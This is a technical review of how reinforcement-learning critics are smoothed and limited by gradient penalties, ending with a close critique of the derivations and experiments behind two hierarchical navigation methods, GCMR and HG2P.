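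A critic also needs to distinguish good states from bad ones. The average rewards that Gao and colleagues list for their Walker2d datasets work out to about 4.7 per step for expert transitions and almost nothing for random ones. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a state from which the expert keeps walking has a value of about 470, while a state just before a fall has a value near zero, so the critic has to fit a large difference between them. Changing a single action usually matters much less, because the policy can correct the effect at the next step.

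The last reason is that a state penalty doesn't directly address the problem, because the actor follows the action gradient. A critic can be flat in the state but steep in the action. For example, $Q(s,a) = 100a$ has a state gradient of zero and an action gradient of 100.

If scale were the whole explanation, a higher threshold would make the state penalty work. Wang and colleagues do penalise state gradients in HG2P, but they compute the threshold.

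### Smoothing over a neighbourhood

A gradient penalty can miss steep places between the sampled points. Shen, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Robust and Smooth Policy*, instead compare the critic's values at two separate states. For each recorded state $s$, they search a ball of radius $\varepsilon$ for the state $\tilde s$ at which the value of the same action differs most, and add

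$$\lambda\,\max_{\|\tilde s-s\|\le\varepsilon}\big(Q_\phi(s,a)-Q_\phi(\tilde s,a)\big)^2$$

to the critic's loss. The search starts from a random disturbance and takes ten steps uphill. For the earlier example $0.01\cos(200\pi x)$, whose slope is zero at every sampled point, a search of radius 0.005 can find a value lower by 0.02.

If the critic is linear across a Euclidean ball of radius $\varepsilon$, the largest squared difference is $\varepsilon^2$ times the squared gradient norm. The regulariser then acts like a gradient penalty with weight $\lambda\varepsilon^2$ and a threshold of zero, so it penalises every slope, including correct ones. Shen and colleagues chose $\varepsilon$ between 0.00001 and 0.1 and $\lambda$ between 0.01 and 100 by grid search. The effective weight could therefore lie anywhere from $10^{-12}$ to 1, so the penalty may have been far weaker than the one that failed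 for Gao and colleagues.

They tested two versions with DDPG, one that smooths the critic and one that smooths the actor. Both learned better policies than plain DDPG across ten training runs per task, and both lost reward more slowly as random or adversarial errors in the observed state grew. Smoothing a critic with respect to the state can help, at least with settings tuned for the purpose. But smoothing the actor helped in much the same way, so the results give no strong reason to prefer the critic.

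In offline learning, a smooth critic can also overvalue states outside the data. Suppose the data cover only the safe side of a ledge, where the ground is worth 10. A smooth critic will give the space just beyond the edge a value near 10 as well. An online agent would correct this estimate after falling once, but an offline agent can't. *RORL* (Yang, Bai and colleagues, 2022) addresses this partly by penalizing values at disturbed states more for being too high than for being too low, while still searching over a ball around each state. With its parameter $\tau$ at 0.2, an excess of 1 adds 0.8 to the loss and a shortfall of 1 adds 0.2.

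They also train several critics and lower the values where the critics disagree. If three critics give 8, 10 and 12 for a disturbed state and the action the policy would take there, the standard deviation is 1.6, and each critic's target is its own value minus 1.6. Disagreement is usually largest where data are scarce, so this mostly lowers the values of unfamiliar states.

Yang and colleagues trained CQL on Walker2d with and without their smoothing loss, then disturbed each observation in the direction that changed the policy most. The smoothed version kept more of its performance, especially under large disturbances. The full method also smooths the policy and uses the ensemble of critics, so its strong benchmark scores don't measure what critic smoothing alone contributes.

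### A radius that follows the robot's movement

All these methods require a radius or a strength to be chosen by hand. *L2C2* (Kobayashi, 2022) takes the radius from the data. For a transition from $s$ to $s'$, the neighbourhood is a box centred on $s$ with $s'$ at one corner. If a joint turns by three degrees during the step, the box extends three degrees either way along that coordinate. The method samples a state $\tilde s$ from the box and penalises the squared difference between the values of $s$ and $\tilde s$, with more weight when $\tilde s$ is close to $s$. It applies the same kind of penalty to the policy.

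The size of the box adapts to each task's units, which is convenient, but the size of a movement is a poor guide to where a function should be smooth. When a foot hits the floor, for example, the box is large and spans the impact, where the value may change sharply. A coordinate that does not move gets almost no smoothing, even if its sensor is noisy.

Kobayashi notes that every neighbourhood would ideally have its own Lipschitz constant, small where the function should be smooth and large where it has to jump. Nobody can tune so many constants by hand, so L2C2 uses the same penalty weights everywhere. During training, where fitting the data requires a steep function, the main loss is large and outweighs the penalty. This works only if the main loss is reliable, because a critic trained on its own mistaken targets can stay steep where it should be smooth.

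In four simulated tasks with noisy observations, L2C2 raised the average reward on Hopper from 1,562 to 2,092 and made small gains on the other three. An older method, CAPS, smoothed the policies so strongly that rewards fell on every task. Without the value term, L2C2 still reached 1,999 on Hopper, and the difference from 2,092 means little given standard deviations of more than 500. On two of the other tasks, the version without the value term scored slightly higher. The tests used a value function of the state alone, $V(s)$, so they are even weaker evidence about smoothing a Q-function. Kobayashi suggests that slowly changing target networks and an ensemble had already stabilised the values. When the target networks changed faster, the value term seemed to help on a pendulum task, where the score was 376 with it and 284 without it.

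Kobayashi and Yamanaka (2026) redesigned the method four years later, in *Redesigning Regularization for Effective Policy Smoothing*, and found that the original had barely smoothed the policy either. They identify three causes. First, the method measures distance by the largest coordinate, and among many random coordinates, one is nearly always close to its limit. With 17 state variables, the average distance is 94 per cent of the maximum, so nearly every sample gets close to the minimum weight. Second, the measure of difference between policies levels off when the policies are far apart, which is where smoothing is most needed. Third, the loss averages over the batch, although a Lipschitz constant depends on the worst case.

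Any penalty that averages over samples has this third problem to some degree. The gradient penalty reduces the problem by squaring the excess, so a gradient norm 9 above the threshold is penalized 81 times as much as one 1 above it. Kobayashi and Yamanaka go further and use a loss that gives extra priority to the largest terms in each batch.

The revised method produced smoother actions in all three benchmark tasks with both learning algorithms, and raised the reward in five of the six combinations of task and algorithm. On a real four-legged robot, it reduced joint speeds, torques and energy use with about the same tracking error. In a test with double the sideways speed and no pauses between commands, the robot fell when using the ordinary policy but kept walking when using the smoothed one.

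These gains come from smoothing the policy. Kobayashi and Yamanaka believe that the good results others had with the original L2C2 were an indirect effect of its value term. The 2022 ablation gives little support for that, since removing the term hardly changed the results. The smoothing strength also still has to be tuned, and Kobayashi and Yamanaka leave automatic tuning to future work. In a simulated task that rewards a four-legged robot for speed, stronger smoothing steadily lowered the reward.

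### Building the limit into the network

Spectral normalisation divides a layer's weights by their spectral norm and needs neither samples nor a neighbourhood. Normalising every layer of a ReLU critic gives it a Lipschitz constant of at most 1 jointly over all states and actions. No penalty provides such a global guarantee, but the bound is often far too strict. A network normalised this way cannot represent even the first cart's Q-function, which has a state slope of 1.82.

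In 2021, Gogianu and colleagues used the technique to normalise only one layer of an agent that learned Atari games, so the other layers could still make the function as steep as necessary. With this change, a fairly simple agent performed as well as Rainbow, a more elaborate one. They then recovered most of the gain by changing only the size of the weight updates, without normalising the layer. The benefit therefore came mainly from easier optimisation, so the result is weak evidence that a small Lipschitz constant helps.

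*Stabilizing the Q-Gradient Field for Policy Smoothness in Actor-Critic Methods* (Lee, Kwak and colleagues, 2026) reports that learning collapsed when spectral normalisation was applied to TD3's critics. The average return fell from 228 to −970 on a lunar landing task and from 4,834 to 14 on Walker2d. The agents had learned to do almost nothing useful, so their actions were perfectly smooth, with an oscillation score of 0.00.

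### When a flatter critic makes a jumpier policy

In the same paper, Lee and colleagues show why flattening a critic can make the policy less steady. They assume that the critic is twice differentiable and that the best action lies at a peak inside the permitted range. If $M$ bounds how fast the critic's action gradient changes with the state, and $\mu > 0$ is the minimum curvature of the peak, then the best action changes with the state at a rate of at most $M/\mu$. Flattening the critic can lower $\mu$, which raises this bound.

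For example, let $Q(s,a) = 2sa - 2a^2$, so that $M = 2$, $\mu = 4$, and the best action is $0.5s$. Suppose smoothing flattens the critic to $sa - 0.5a^2$. All its second derivatives are smaller, but the curvature $\mu$ has shrunk by a factor of four and $M$ only by a factor of two. The best action is now $s$, so the policy reacts twice as strongly to a sensor error. The agent may still lose little by taking a wrong action, as with the jumping policy for $Q = s\cdot a$, but motors wear out faster when commands jitter.

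A cap on the action gradient also limits the curvature. A peak with constant curvature $\mu$ has a slope of $\mu d$ at distance $d$ from its top. If actions run from −1 to 1 and the peak is in the middle, $d$ is at most 1, so a slope limit of 1 allows a curvature of at most 1.

Lee and colleagues tested a penalty on the critic's gradient with respect to the action. The penalty had no threshold, so it flattened gentle slopes as well as steep ones. On the lunar landing task, every weight they tried made the actions oscillate more than no penalty did. On Walker2d, a weight of 0.01 lowered the oscillation score from 1.99 to 1.66 and slightly raised the return. A weight of 1 made both worse than they were without a penalty, and a weight of 10 destroyed the policy. These results fit their theory but don't settle how well a one-sided penalty would work, since it leaves slopes below the threshold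 alone.

The paper's own method, PAVE, does not restrict the size of the gradient. One term keeps the action gradient similar at slightly disturbed states, a second keeps it similar from one time step to the next, and a third, the curvature term, penalises peaks that are too flat. On Walker2d with TD3, PAVE lowered the oscillation score to 1.27 and raised the return from 4,834 to 5,563. The curvature term was essential. In a separate set of runs, the first two terms without it gave a score of 2.10, worse than the plain critic's 1.83.

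The theory assumes that the critic has a proper peak in the action, but in five of the six tasks ordinary critics had one at only 14 to 47 per cent of visited states and actions. PAVE raised this to between 64 and nearly 100 per cent. PAVE also needs a smooth activation function in place of ReLU, whose second derivatives are zero almost everywhere, and Lee and colleagues tuned its three weights separately for different tasks. Adding PAVE to TD3 made training take 0.99 to 1.38 times as long to converge. PAVE's return on Walker2d barely changed when the noise grew tenfold, but plain TD3 lost only 3 per cent, so the noise was too mild to show much advantage for PAVE.

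### How steep a critic should be

Unlike PAVE, a gradient penalty requires choosing a limit on the gradient. Gao and colleagues set this limit to 1 on all seven of their tasks. They don't calculate it from their theorem, which they cite only to argue that some bound exists.

On Walker2d, a slope limit of 1 happens to be reasonable, except perhaps near a fall. The robot has six motors with commands between −1 and 1, so the two most distant actions are 4.9 apart, and a slope of 1 lets their values differ by at most 4.9. A bad action loses about that much reward if the policy recovers immediately, since an expert earns 4.7 per step. But an action that topples the robot can lose nearly 470, so the critic may need to be far steeper near a fall.

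The match also depends on the units of reward. If a designer multiplied all rewards by ten, a threshold of 1 would flatten most of the correct slopes. It depends on the policy too, which changes throughout training. A threshold of 1 suits the second cart with $k=1$ but is far too low for the weaker policies. Setting the threshold properly requires knowing how much a slightly different action can change the rewards over the rest of the task.

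## Setting the threshold with a learned dynamics model

An action's effect on later rewards depends on the reward function and on how the environment responds. GCMR, the first of the two Tongji methods, computes its threshold from both. In hierarchical control, the designer writes the lower level's reward as a simple formula, so the agent only has to learn how the environment responds.

### Subgoals and the lower level's reward

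Goal-conditioned hierarchical control splits a long task between two policies. Suppose a simulated four-legged robot, known as the ant, has to find its way around a U-shaped corridor. Every ten steps, the higher-level policy picks a subgoal, such as a point four metres further along. At every step, the lower-level policy reads the state and the subgoal and sets the ant's eight motors. The higher level collects the task's own reward, which may come only at the final target. The lower level's reward is minus the remaining distance to the subgoal,

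$$r = -\|g - \varphi(s')\|,$$

where $g$ is the subgoal, $s'$ is the next state and $\varphi$ picks out the coordinates that the subgoal refers to, here the ant's position. If the subgoal is four metres away and the ant moves half a metre towards it, the reward is −3.5. The lower level therefore gets useful feedback at every step, even if the ant has never reached the target.

GCMR builds on HIRO, which Nachum, Lee and colleagues (2018) introduced in *Data-Efficient Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*. Both levels learn from stored experience, but the higher level's records go out of date as the lower level changes. In an old record, the subgoal "four metres east" might have left the ant stuck against a wall, although the current lower level would get there easily. HIRO therefore relabels old records, choosing from ten candidate subgoals: the original, the movement that actually happened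 and eight random draws around that movement. It keeps the one under which the current lower-level policy would come closest to repeating the recorded actions. GCMR does much the same, but uses its dynamics model to predict which states the current policy would pass through.

Relabelling can train the higher level to issue subgoals that the lower level has never pursued. Wang and colleagues plotted relabelled subgoals from a large maze and found that relabelling had introduced some outside the original distribution. The lower-level critic has no data on which actions work for such subgoals, so its values and slopes there are extrapolations, and the actor still follows those slopes. Because the lower level moves the robot, a bad action can cause a collision or a fall.

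### From a predicted distance to a threshold

GCMR trains an ensemble of five neural networks as its dynamics model. Each network takes a state and an action and outputs a Gaussian distribution over the next state. Training maximizes the likelihood of the recorded next states. For each prediction, GCMR picks one of the five networks at random. It starts using the model after the agent has taken 20,000 steps in a maze or 10,000 with a robot arm, and then retrains it every 2,000 or 500 steps, respectively.

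To set the threshold, GCMR draws a batch of states and subgoals from the lower level's replay buffer and lets the current actor choose an action for each. It feeds the states and actions through the model, computes the distance from each predicted position to its subgoal, and differentiates that distance with respect to the action. This gives one gradient per sample, with an entry for each motor. The length of the longest gradient in the batch is $\hat L_r$, an estimate of how steeply the reward can change with the action. The threshold is

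$$c = \frac{\sqrt{N}\,\hat L_r}{1-\gamma},$$

where $N$ is the number of action dimensions. This is the looser form of the bound from Gao and colleagues, which is safe only if an action never affects a later reward more than it can affect the immediate one.

Suppose that, in the steepest sample, one extra unit of command to the first motor brings the ant 0.12 metres closer to its subgoal, one extra unit to the second brings it 0.16 metres closer, and the other six motors have no effect. The gradient's length is then $\sqrt{0.12^2+0.16^2} = 0.2$. GCMR applies the penalty to the lower level's critic, which has a discount factor of 0.95, so with eight motors the threshold is $2.83 \times 0.2 \times 20$, or about 11.3. The higher level's discount factor of 0.99 would raise it to about 57.

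GCMR uses the one-sided penalty of Gao and colleagues, with the computed threshold in place of 1. In most tasks the penalty's weight is 1.0, so an action gradient of length 15 adds $(15-11.3)^2$, about 13.7, to the loss, and one of length 10 adds nothing. GCMR applies the penalty at every fifth training step. Wang and colleagues also raised the number of critic updates to five per actor update, because the penalty slows the critic's learning.

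Unlike a fixed threshold, the computed one adapts to the task's units, because $\hat L_r$ grows in proportion to the rewards. It does not grow with the distance to the subgoal, because the gradient measures how far a change in the action moves the ant towards the subgoal in one step, which depends on the subgoal's direction.

The printed formula works for subgoals that specify a desired change of position, as in HIRO. GCMR also allows subgoals that specify a fixed point. For those, the formula subtracts the predicted position twice, which roughly doubles the threshold.

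Even without that slip, the threshold is very loose. The factor $1/(1-\gamma)$ comes from assuming that the policy never corrects the displacement an action causes. In the example, this gives a slope of $0.2/0.05 = 4$. The factor $\sqrt 8$ then raises it to 11.3, although $\hat L_r$ already covers all eight motors together. If the policy halves the displacement at every step, the true slope is only 0.38, so the penalty starts only at about 30 times that slope.

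A limit this loose can still stop a few extreme gradients from dominating training. Suppose that 127 samples in a batch have an action gradient of length 1 and one sample, with an unusual subgoal, has a gradient of length 1,000. If the actor's outputs are equally sensitive to its weights in every sample, that one sample supplies 89 per cent of the total gradient magnitude in the actor's update. If its gradient were limited to a length of 11, it would supply 8 per cent.

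But GCMR takes subgoals from the replay buffer, so it applies the penalty to an unfamiliar subgoal only after the agent has pursued it. Before then, protection depends on how well the critic's smoothness at familiar subgoals extends to the new one. GCMR also computes the penalty only at the actor's current actions, whereas Gao and colleagues draw actions at random from the whole range.

### Errors in the estimate

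The bound requires the largest reward gradient over all states, subgoals and actions, but a batch of 128 samples may not include it. If the gradient's length is 1 in one per cent of cases and 0.2 in the rest, about 28 per cent of batches contain none of the steep cases. With a fresh batch each time, the threshold would be about 57 in most penalised updates and 11.3 in the others. A correct slope of 20 in the steep region would then incur a penalty in roughly a quarter of these updates.

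Wang and colleagues present the low estimate as an advantage, because a tighter limit penalises the gradient more strongly. That may help in practice, but a limit below the true maximum is not an upper bound. The unnecessary factor $\sqrt 8$ happens to offset any underestimate of $L_r$ by a factor of up to 2.8.

The CLEVER method, from *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2018), extrapolates from the maxima of many batches rather than from the maximum of just one. This would make the threshold less variable, but it would take many more passes through the dynamics model.

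The model's steepness can differ from the environment's because the model's derivatives have errors, and taking a maximum tends to select the largest positive errors. If the true gradient has length 0.2 everywhere and the model's estimate has a random error with a standard deviation of 0.05, the largest of 128 estimates is typically about 0.33. The threshold would then be about 19 instead of 11.3. A batch maximum can therefore overestimate the environment's steepest slope even though it underestimates the model's.

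As with the ripple on the cart's critic, a model's derivatives can have large errors even when its predictions are very accurate, because the training objective doesn't penalize derivative errors. Suppose a model predicts the ant's position correctly except for a ripple of $0.001\sin(500a)$ metres in one motor's command $a$. Its predictions are never off by more than a millimetre, but the ripple's slope reaches 0.5 metres per unit of command. That could raise $\hat L_r$ from 0.2 to as much as 0.7 and the threshold to about 40.

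Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2025) point out in *Differentiable Information Enhanced Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* that earlier model-based methods prioritized accurate predictions over accurate gradients. Their own approach uses Sobolev training, which adds the gap between the model's derivatives and the true ones to the training loss. The resulting model outperformed an ordinary dynamics model in their tests, but training it requires a simulator that can supply the true derivatives, which a physical robot cannot do.

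GCMR differentiates only a single predicted step, so it avoids the common problem of gradient errors growing over longer predictions. *Model-Augmented Actor-Critic* (2020) measured gradient errors on a simple linear system whose exact gradient is known. The learned dynamics contributed less error than the learned Q-function, but their contribution grew much larger as the number of predicted steps increased, so one step is the most favourable case. A linear system has no foot contacts, however, so this result may not hold for the ant.

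A later study suggests that model errors matter in practice. In HG2P, Wang and colleagues used GCMR's penalty with a different way of choosing landmarks and tested it in a maze twice the usual size. The penalty helped at first, but performance deteriorated as the agent explored further. They attribute the decline to an inaccurate dynamics model.

If a model's derivatives are good enough, one can use them to train the critic's slope directly. *First-order Sobolev Reinforcement Learning* (2025) trains a critic to match the derivatives of the Bellman target as well as its value. On a one-dimensional control problem with a known solution, this reduced the errors in both the Q-function and its action gradient. *Distributional value gradients for stochastic environments* (2026) extends this kind of training to stochastic environments and gets the derivatives from a learned one-step model. These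 methods need a reasonably accurate derivative at every training point. GCMR needs much less accuracy from its model because it uses only one threshold for the whole batch, and the penalty has no effect until the critic's slope exceeds that threshold. However, the threshold gives the critic no information about which way the value should slope.

### Results in mazes and with robot arms

Wang and colleagues tested GCMR on ten simulated tasks. In five, the ant walks through a maze: a U-shaped maze, a U-shaped maze twice that size, a W-shaped maze, one with a bottleneck barely wide enough to pass through, and one where a random action replaces the agent's choice a quarter of the time. In the sixth, a ball moves through a maze. In the other four, a robot arm reaches for a target, pushes objects or picks up a block. In the main comparison, the agent received no reward until it reached its target.

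GCMR combined with ACLG had the best results on almost all the tasks. ACLG guides the higher level towards landmarks (selected states from past experience) while keeping its subgoals within reach. The combination came a close second to PIG, another landmark-based planner, on reaching for a target and on one of the pushing tasks. Each result is an average over five training runs, with ten test episodes per run at every evaluation. When two methods both succeed 80 per cent of the time, the gap between them at a single evaluation has a standard error of about eight percentage points even if all the episodes are independent, so only large or lasting gaps mean much.

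These scores are for the whole of GCMR, which combines the penalty with model-based relabelling and one-step planning. The planning term trains the lower-level actor to move towards states to which the higher-level critic assigns high values. Wang and colleagues conclude that relabelling had little effect, perhaps because prediction errors build up over several steps, and that the penalty and the planning both helped significantly. In a separate test, removing the planning term lowered final performance on several tasks, so the penalty does not account for the whole improvement over ACLG.

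The extra critic updates are another possible explanation. Wang and colleagues tested this in the U-shaped ant maze by giving rival methods five critic updates as well, and the rivals improved. ACLG with five updates at first outperformed a version of GCMR without the extra updates, but GCMR later overtook it. More critic training therefore explains some of the early speed but not GCMR's final advantage in that maze. This control compares ACLG with GCMR as a whole, so the later advantage could come from the planning term.

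The ablation tests the penalty more directly. With the other parts of GCMR in place, the agent reached a higher final success rate with the penalty than without it. However, the published algorithm puts the five critic updates inside the penalty step, so if the researchers switched off that whole step, the agent without the penalty also had less critic training.

The tests of different penalty weights avoid this problem because changing the weight does not change the number of updates. Weights of 1.0 or more improved final performance, and 1.0 was best in most environments, but the bottleneck maze needed 10. The results were similar when Wang and colleagues used GCMR without ACLG in the U-shaped maze, so the benefit does not depend on landmark planning. These tests are the best evidence that the penalty itself helps, though Wang and colleagues chose the weight on the same kinds of task they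 reported results on.

They also looked for signs that the critic generalises better. After 300,000 steps in the U-shaped maze, they shifted the distribution of states to imitate unfamiliar situations and compared the critics' values. The critic trained with the penalty gave higher values to similar states and actions. They interpret this as robust generalisation, but higher values are not necessarily more accurate. The lower level's reward is never positive, so a critic that always outputs zero would give the highest possible values without having learned anything. Values that are too high would also mislead the landmark planner. Comparing the values with the returns the agent earned from the shifted states would show whether the higher values are more accurate.

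Their second sign is that the penalty left fewer of the weights in the actor's last layer close to zero. They cite research in which uncertainty about a network's weights improved generalisation. But a wide spread of weights across a layer is different from uncertainty about each weight, and standard weight decay does the opposite, pulling weights towards zero to reduce overfitting.

None of these experiments tests whether the dynamics model improves the threshold. That would require a comparison, with everything else unchanged, to a constant threshold, such as the limit of 1 that Gao and colleagues used or a value tuned for each maze. It would also help to know how often the critic's gradient exceeded the computed threshold, because if it rarely did, a constant of roughly the right size might work just as well.

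## Setting the threshold without a dynamics model

GCMR needs a dynamics model because it limits the critic's slope with respect to the action, and where an action leads depends on the environment. HG2P, the second Tongji method, limits the slope with respect to the state and the subgoal. Wang and colleagues derive thresholds for these two slopes from the gradient of the higher-level policy, the network that turns a state into a subgoal. The agent already has this network and can differentiate it exactly, so it doesn't need a model to predict the next state.

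These slopes also matter for HG2P's landmark planning. The agent builds a graph of landmarks, where each edge's length is the negative of the lower-level critic's value for the trip between two landmarks. It deletes edges above a preset length, finds the shortest path to the final goal and steers the higher level towards the first landmark on that path. If the critic gives an unfamiliar pair of landmarks a value of −5 when the true value is −80, the graph gains a false shortcut. Limiting the slope keeps the value of an unfamiliar pair close to the values of similar pairs in the data.

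### From the proposition to the loss

The derivation starts from a bound for any agent with deterministic dynamics and a differentiable policy and reward. Let $L_r$ limit the length of the reward's gradient in the state. Let $L_S$, which must be at most 1, limit the Frobenius norm of the Jacobian $\partial s_{t+1}/\partial s_t$, the matrix of derivatives of the next state with respect to the current one. With $N_s$ state coordinates, Proposition 1 states that

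$$\|\nabla_s Q(s,a)\|_F \;\le\; \frac{\sqrt{N_s}\,L_r}{1-\gamma L_S}.$$

Corollary 1 applies this to the lower level, whose reward is minus the distance to the subgoal. As before, $g$ is the subgoal and $\varphi$ picks out the matching state coordinates. Write $\pi_h$ for the higher-level policy. Let $\eta$ be 1 if subgoals are fixed points and 0 if they are desired changes of position. The reward is then $-\|g-\eta\varphi(s')\|$. By the chain rule, its gradient in the current state is at most $L_S$ times its gradient in the next state. The derivative of a distance is a unit vector times the derivative of whatever is inside the norm, so the gradient in the next state is no longer than $\|\nabla_s g-\eta\nabla_s\varphi\|_F$. Wang and colleagues then replace $g$ by the output of the higher-level policy. The remaining factor, $L_S/(1-\gamma L_S)$, grows with $L_S$, so they set $L_S$ to its largest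 permitted value, 1, and obtain

$$\|\nabla_s Q\|_F \;\le\; \frac{\sqrt{N_s}}{1-\gamma}\,\sup\|\nabla_s\pi_h-\eta\nabla_s\varphi\|_F.$$

No property of the environment appears in this formula. Since $\varphi$ simply copies $N_g$ coordinates out of the state, its gradient has a Frobenius norm of $\sqrt{N_g}$. Separating the two gradients, and repeating the argument for the subgoal, gives the thresholds

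$$B_s = \frac{\sqrt{N_s}}{1-\gamma}\max\|\nabla_s\pi_h\|_F+\eta\sqrt{N_g},$$

$$B_g = \frac{\sqrt{N_g}}{1-\gamma}\Big(\sqrt{N_g}+\eta\max\Big\|\frac{1}{\varphi(\nabla_s\pi_h)}\Big\|_F\Big),$$

where the fraction in the second line stands for the inverse of the policy's Jacobian. Both maxima run over a batch from the higher level's replay buffer. The penalty added to the lower-level critic's loss is

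$$\lambda\,\mathbb{E}\Big(\max(0,\|\nabla_s Q\|_F-B_s)^2+\max(0,\|\nabla_g Q\|_F-B_g)^2\Big).$$

This average uses states and subgoals from the lower level's replay buffer and actions from the current lower-level policy. The recommended weight $\lambda$ is 0.0001, compared with 1.0 in most of GCMR's tasks. At this weight, a state gradient has to exceed its threshold by 100 to add 1 to the loss. As in GCMR, the critic updates five times for each actor update, and the penalty applies at every fifth training step.

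HG2P also adds Gaussian noise to the states and subgoals before it computes the penalty. As Blondé and colleagues point out, a penalty on small batches gives smoothness only near the sampled points. The noise spreads those points out, so the penalty can cover subgoals the agent has not yet pursued, which GCMR's penalty cannot do. The variance is generally 2 in mazes 12 units wide and 4 in mazes twice that size. A shift of one or two units is sensible for position, but the method adds the noise to the whole state. A joint angle in radians would typically shift by around 80 degrees, so many of the penalised points would be postures the robot never takes.

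### Dynamics that never stretch

The problems described from here to the end of the worked example come from an independent check of each step against simple cases. Wang and colleagues do not discuss them.

HG2P replaces the dynamics model with the assumption $L_S\le1$, which is much stricter than it looks. If a state with 30 coordinates stays the same from one step to the next, as when a robot stands still, the Jacobian of the transition is the identity matrix. Its Frobenius norm is $\sqrt{30}$, or about 5.5, which violates the assumption. *Dreaming Smoothly and Sample Efficiently with Gradient Penalized Latent Dynamics* (Sonigra and Kumar, 2026) proves that the squared slope of a function, averaged over random directions, equals the squared Frobenius norm of its Jacobian divided by the number of inputs. With 30 coordinates and a norm of at most 1, a typical small disturbance would therefore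 have to shrink to 18 per cent of its size or less in one step.

The proof requires only that the Jacobian never stretch a disturbance in any direction, and a persisting state meets that condition. $L_S$ must then cover both the first step, whose action is fixed, and the later steps, where the policy responds to the changed state. The factor $\sqrt{N_s}$ is also unnecessary, because $L_r$ already limits the whole gradient, and the version of the bound in Zhang and colleagues does not include it. With 30 coordinates, the factor makes Wang and colleagues' bound 5.5 times as large as their assumptions require, although they call the bound tight.

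Even the weaker condition fails for a body that coasts. Suppose each step adds a tenth of the velocity to the position and leaves the velocity unchanged. If the body is far from its target and nothing corrects its course, then at $\gamma=0.95$, the discount factor of GCMR's lower level, the value has a slope of 20 in position and 40 in velocity. The gradient has length 45, more than twice the limit of $1/(1-\gamma)=20$ given by setting $L_S$ to 1. In a robot with 30 state coordinates, the spare factor of 5.5 would happen to cover the difference.

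The threshold would not cover a collision. Two ants might be a centimetre apart at the corner of a wall, each four metres from its subgoal. If one gets stuck on the corner, its value is −80. If the other gets past and moves half a metre per step, its value is about −13. That is a difference of about 67 over one centimetre, or an average slope of about 6,700 per metre.

Measurements from another navigation task support the same conclusion. In *Curriculum-Adapted Robust Reinforcement Learning for UAV Deconfliction in Adversarial Environments*, Panda, Perrusquía and Guo (2025) used neighbouring samples from a simulated drone to estimate Lipschitz constants of 0.505 for the reward, 6.05 for the critic and 1.42 for the transitions. With $\gamma=0.99$, this transition constant makes the standard bound infinite, although the critic's estimated constant is modest.

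### Which slope the corollary bounds

The corollary has a deeper problem in the step that introduces the higher-level policy. If this policy always picks the point four metres east of the ant, moving the ant by a metre moves the subgoal by a metre. This makes $\nabla_s\pi_h$ equal to $\nabla_s\varphi$, so the corollary's bound on the state slope is zero.

Zero is the right slope when the ant and its subgoal move together across open ground, because the lower level's task and value do not change. But the lower-level critic takes the subgoal as a separate input, so its state gradient measures how the value changes when the ant moves and the subgoal stays fixed. If the ant covers half a metre per step and stops at the subgoal, starting slightly further away changes the reward by that same small distance at each of eight steps. With $\gamma=0.95$ the slope is 6.7. HG2P therefore takes a bound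 on the slope when both move and applies it to the slope when only the ant moves. Wang and colleagues themselves specify that a fixed-point subgoal stays the same until the higher level next makes a decision.

With the subgoal fixed, the reward's slope with respect to the next position is exactly 1, and the higher-level policy matters only when it picks a new subgoal. If the critic values each subgoal as though it stayed in force, and disturbances never grow, the critic's slope with respect to the state is at most $1/(1-\gamma)$, or 20. Computing this bound requires neither a dynamics model nor the higher-level policy. The bound still relies on the doubtful assumption that disturbances never grow, but it replaces the whole calculation with a single constant.

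Subgoals that specify a change of position make the mismatch worse, because the second term of $B_s$ disappears. A higher-level policy that always output "four metres east" would have a gradient of zero, so the threshold would also be zero. The penalty would then push the critic's output towards being independent of the state, even when a wall is in the ant's way.

### A lost factor and an inverted Jacobian

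The last step towards $B_s$ contains an algebraic slip. In the corollary, the factor $\sqrt{N_s}/(1-\gamma)$ multiplies the whole difference between the two gradients. After the split it should multiply both terms, but the second term has lost it. Take 30 state coordinates, two subgoal coordinates, fixed-point subgoals, a policy gradient of 0.1 and $\gamma=0.99$. The corollary then allows a slope of up to

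$$\frac{\sqrt{30}}{0.01}\,\big(0.1+\sqrt2\big)\approx 829,$$

while the threshold in the loss is $54.8+1.4$, or about 56. At $\gamma=0.95$ the two figures are 166 and 12. The factor is still in place in the corresponding step for the subgoal, which suggests an oversight, but the final loss repeats it. The slip does make the threshold far less loose.

The derivation of the subgoal threshold inverts the Jacobian of the higher-level policy, which describes how the subgoal depends on the state, to find how the state depends on the subgoal. This works when the subgoal is a one-to-one function of the state near the point in question, which requires as many subgoal coordinates as state coordinates and an invertible Jacobian. With 30 state coordinates and two subgoal coordinates, different changes of state produce the same change of subgoal, so no inverse exists. One can still invert the two-by-two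 block that relates the subgoal to the ant's position, provided the other 28 coordinates and the final goal stay fixed.

Wang and colleagues assume only that the policy's derivatives are all nonzero. This is neither sufficient nor necessary for the matrix of derivatives to be invertible. A two-by-two matrix of ones has no inverse, and the identity matrix has an inverse even though it contains zeros.

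Even a valid inverse would describe the wrong change. It gives the position the ant would need to be in for the higher level to have chosen a different subgoal, whereas the critic's subgoal gradient changes the subgoal and holds the ant's current state fixed. The ant's later states still change, because the lower-level policy heads for the new point. A sound bound would have to include the lower-level policy's response, which $B_g$ omits.

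To see how the thresholds behave, suppose that subgoals are fixed points and that the higher-level policy shifts its subgoal by some fraction of a metre, in the same direction, for every metre the ant moves. The subgoal does not depend on the other 28 coordinates. The ant again walks four metres to its subgoal over open ground with $\gamma=0.95$, so the true slope is 6.7 in position and, by symmetry, the same in the subgoal.

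| Subgoal shift per metre | State threshold in the loss | With the lost factor restored | Subgoal threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 m | 3.0 | 156 | 4,040 |
| 0.1 m | 16.9 | 170 | 440 |
| 1 m | 156 | 310 | 80 |

The true slopes are the same in every row because, given a subgoal, the lower level's task doesn't depend on how the higher level chose it. Yet the state threshold varies by a factor of about 50, and the subgoal threshold varies inversely by the same factor. In the first row, the penalty flattens a correct state slope and has almost no effect on the subgoal slope. Wang and colleagues suggest that tying the thresholds to the higher-level policy promotes coordination between the two levels. The example doesn't support this, since a higher-level policy that becomes less sensitive to position tightens one threshold and loosens the other for reasons unrelated to the lower level's values.

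### What the method still needs

HG2P is model-free in the sense that it trains no network to predict the next state, but it still uses a good deal of knowledge about the task. Its derivation requires a formula for the lower level's reward, which must be a distance, and a known map $\varphi$ from states to subgoals that copies certain coordinates. Both are available in a maze, where the ant's position is part of its state. A robot that sees only camera images has no coordinates to copy, and Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their method mainly suits navigation tasks where the agent knows its position accurately.

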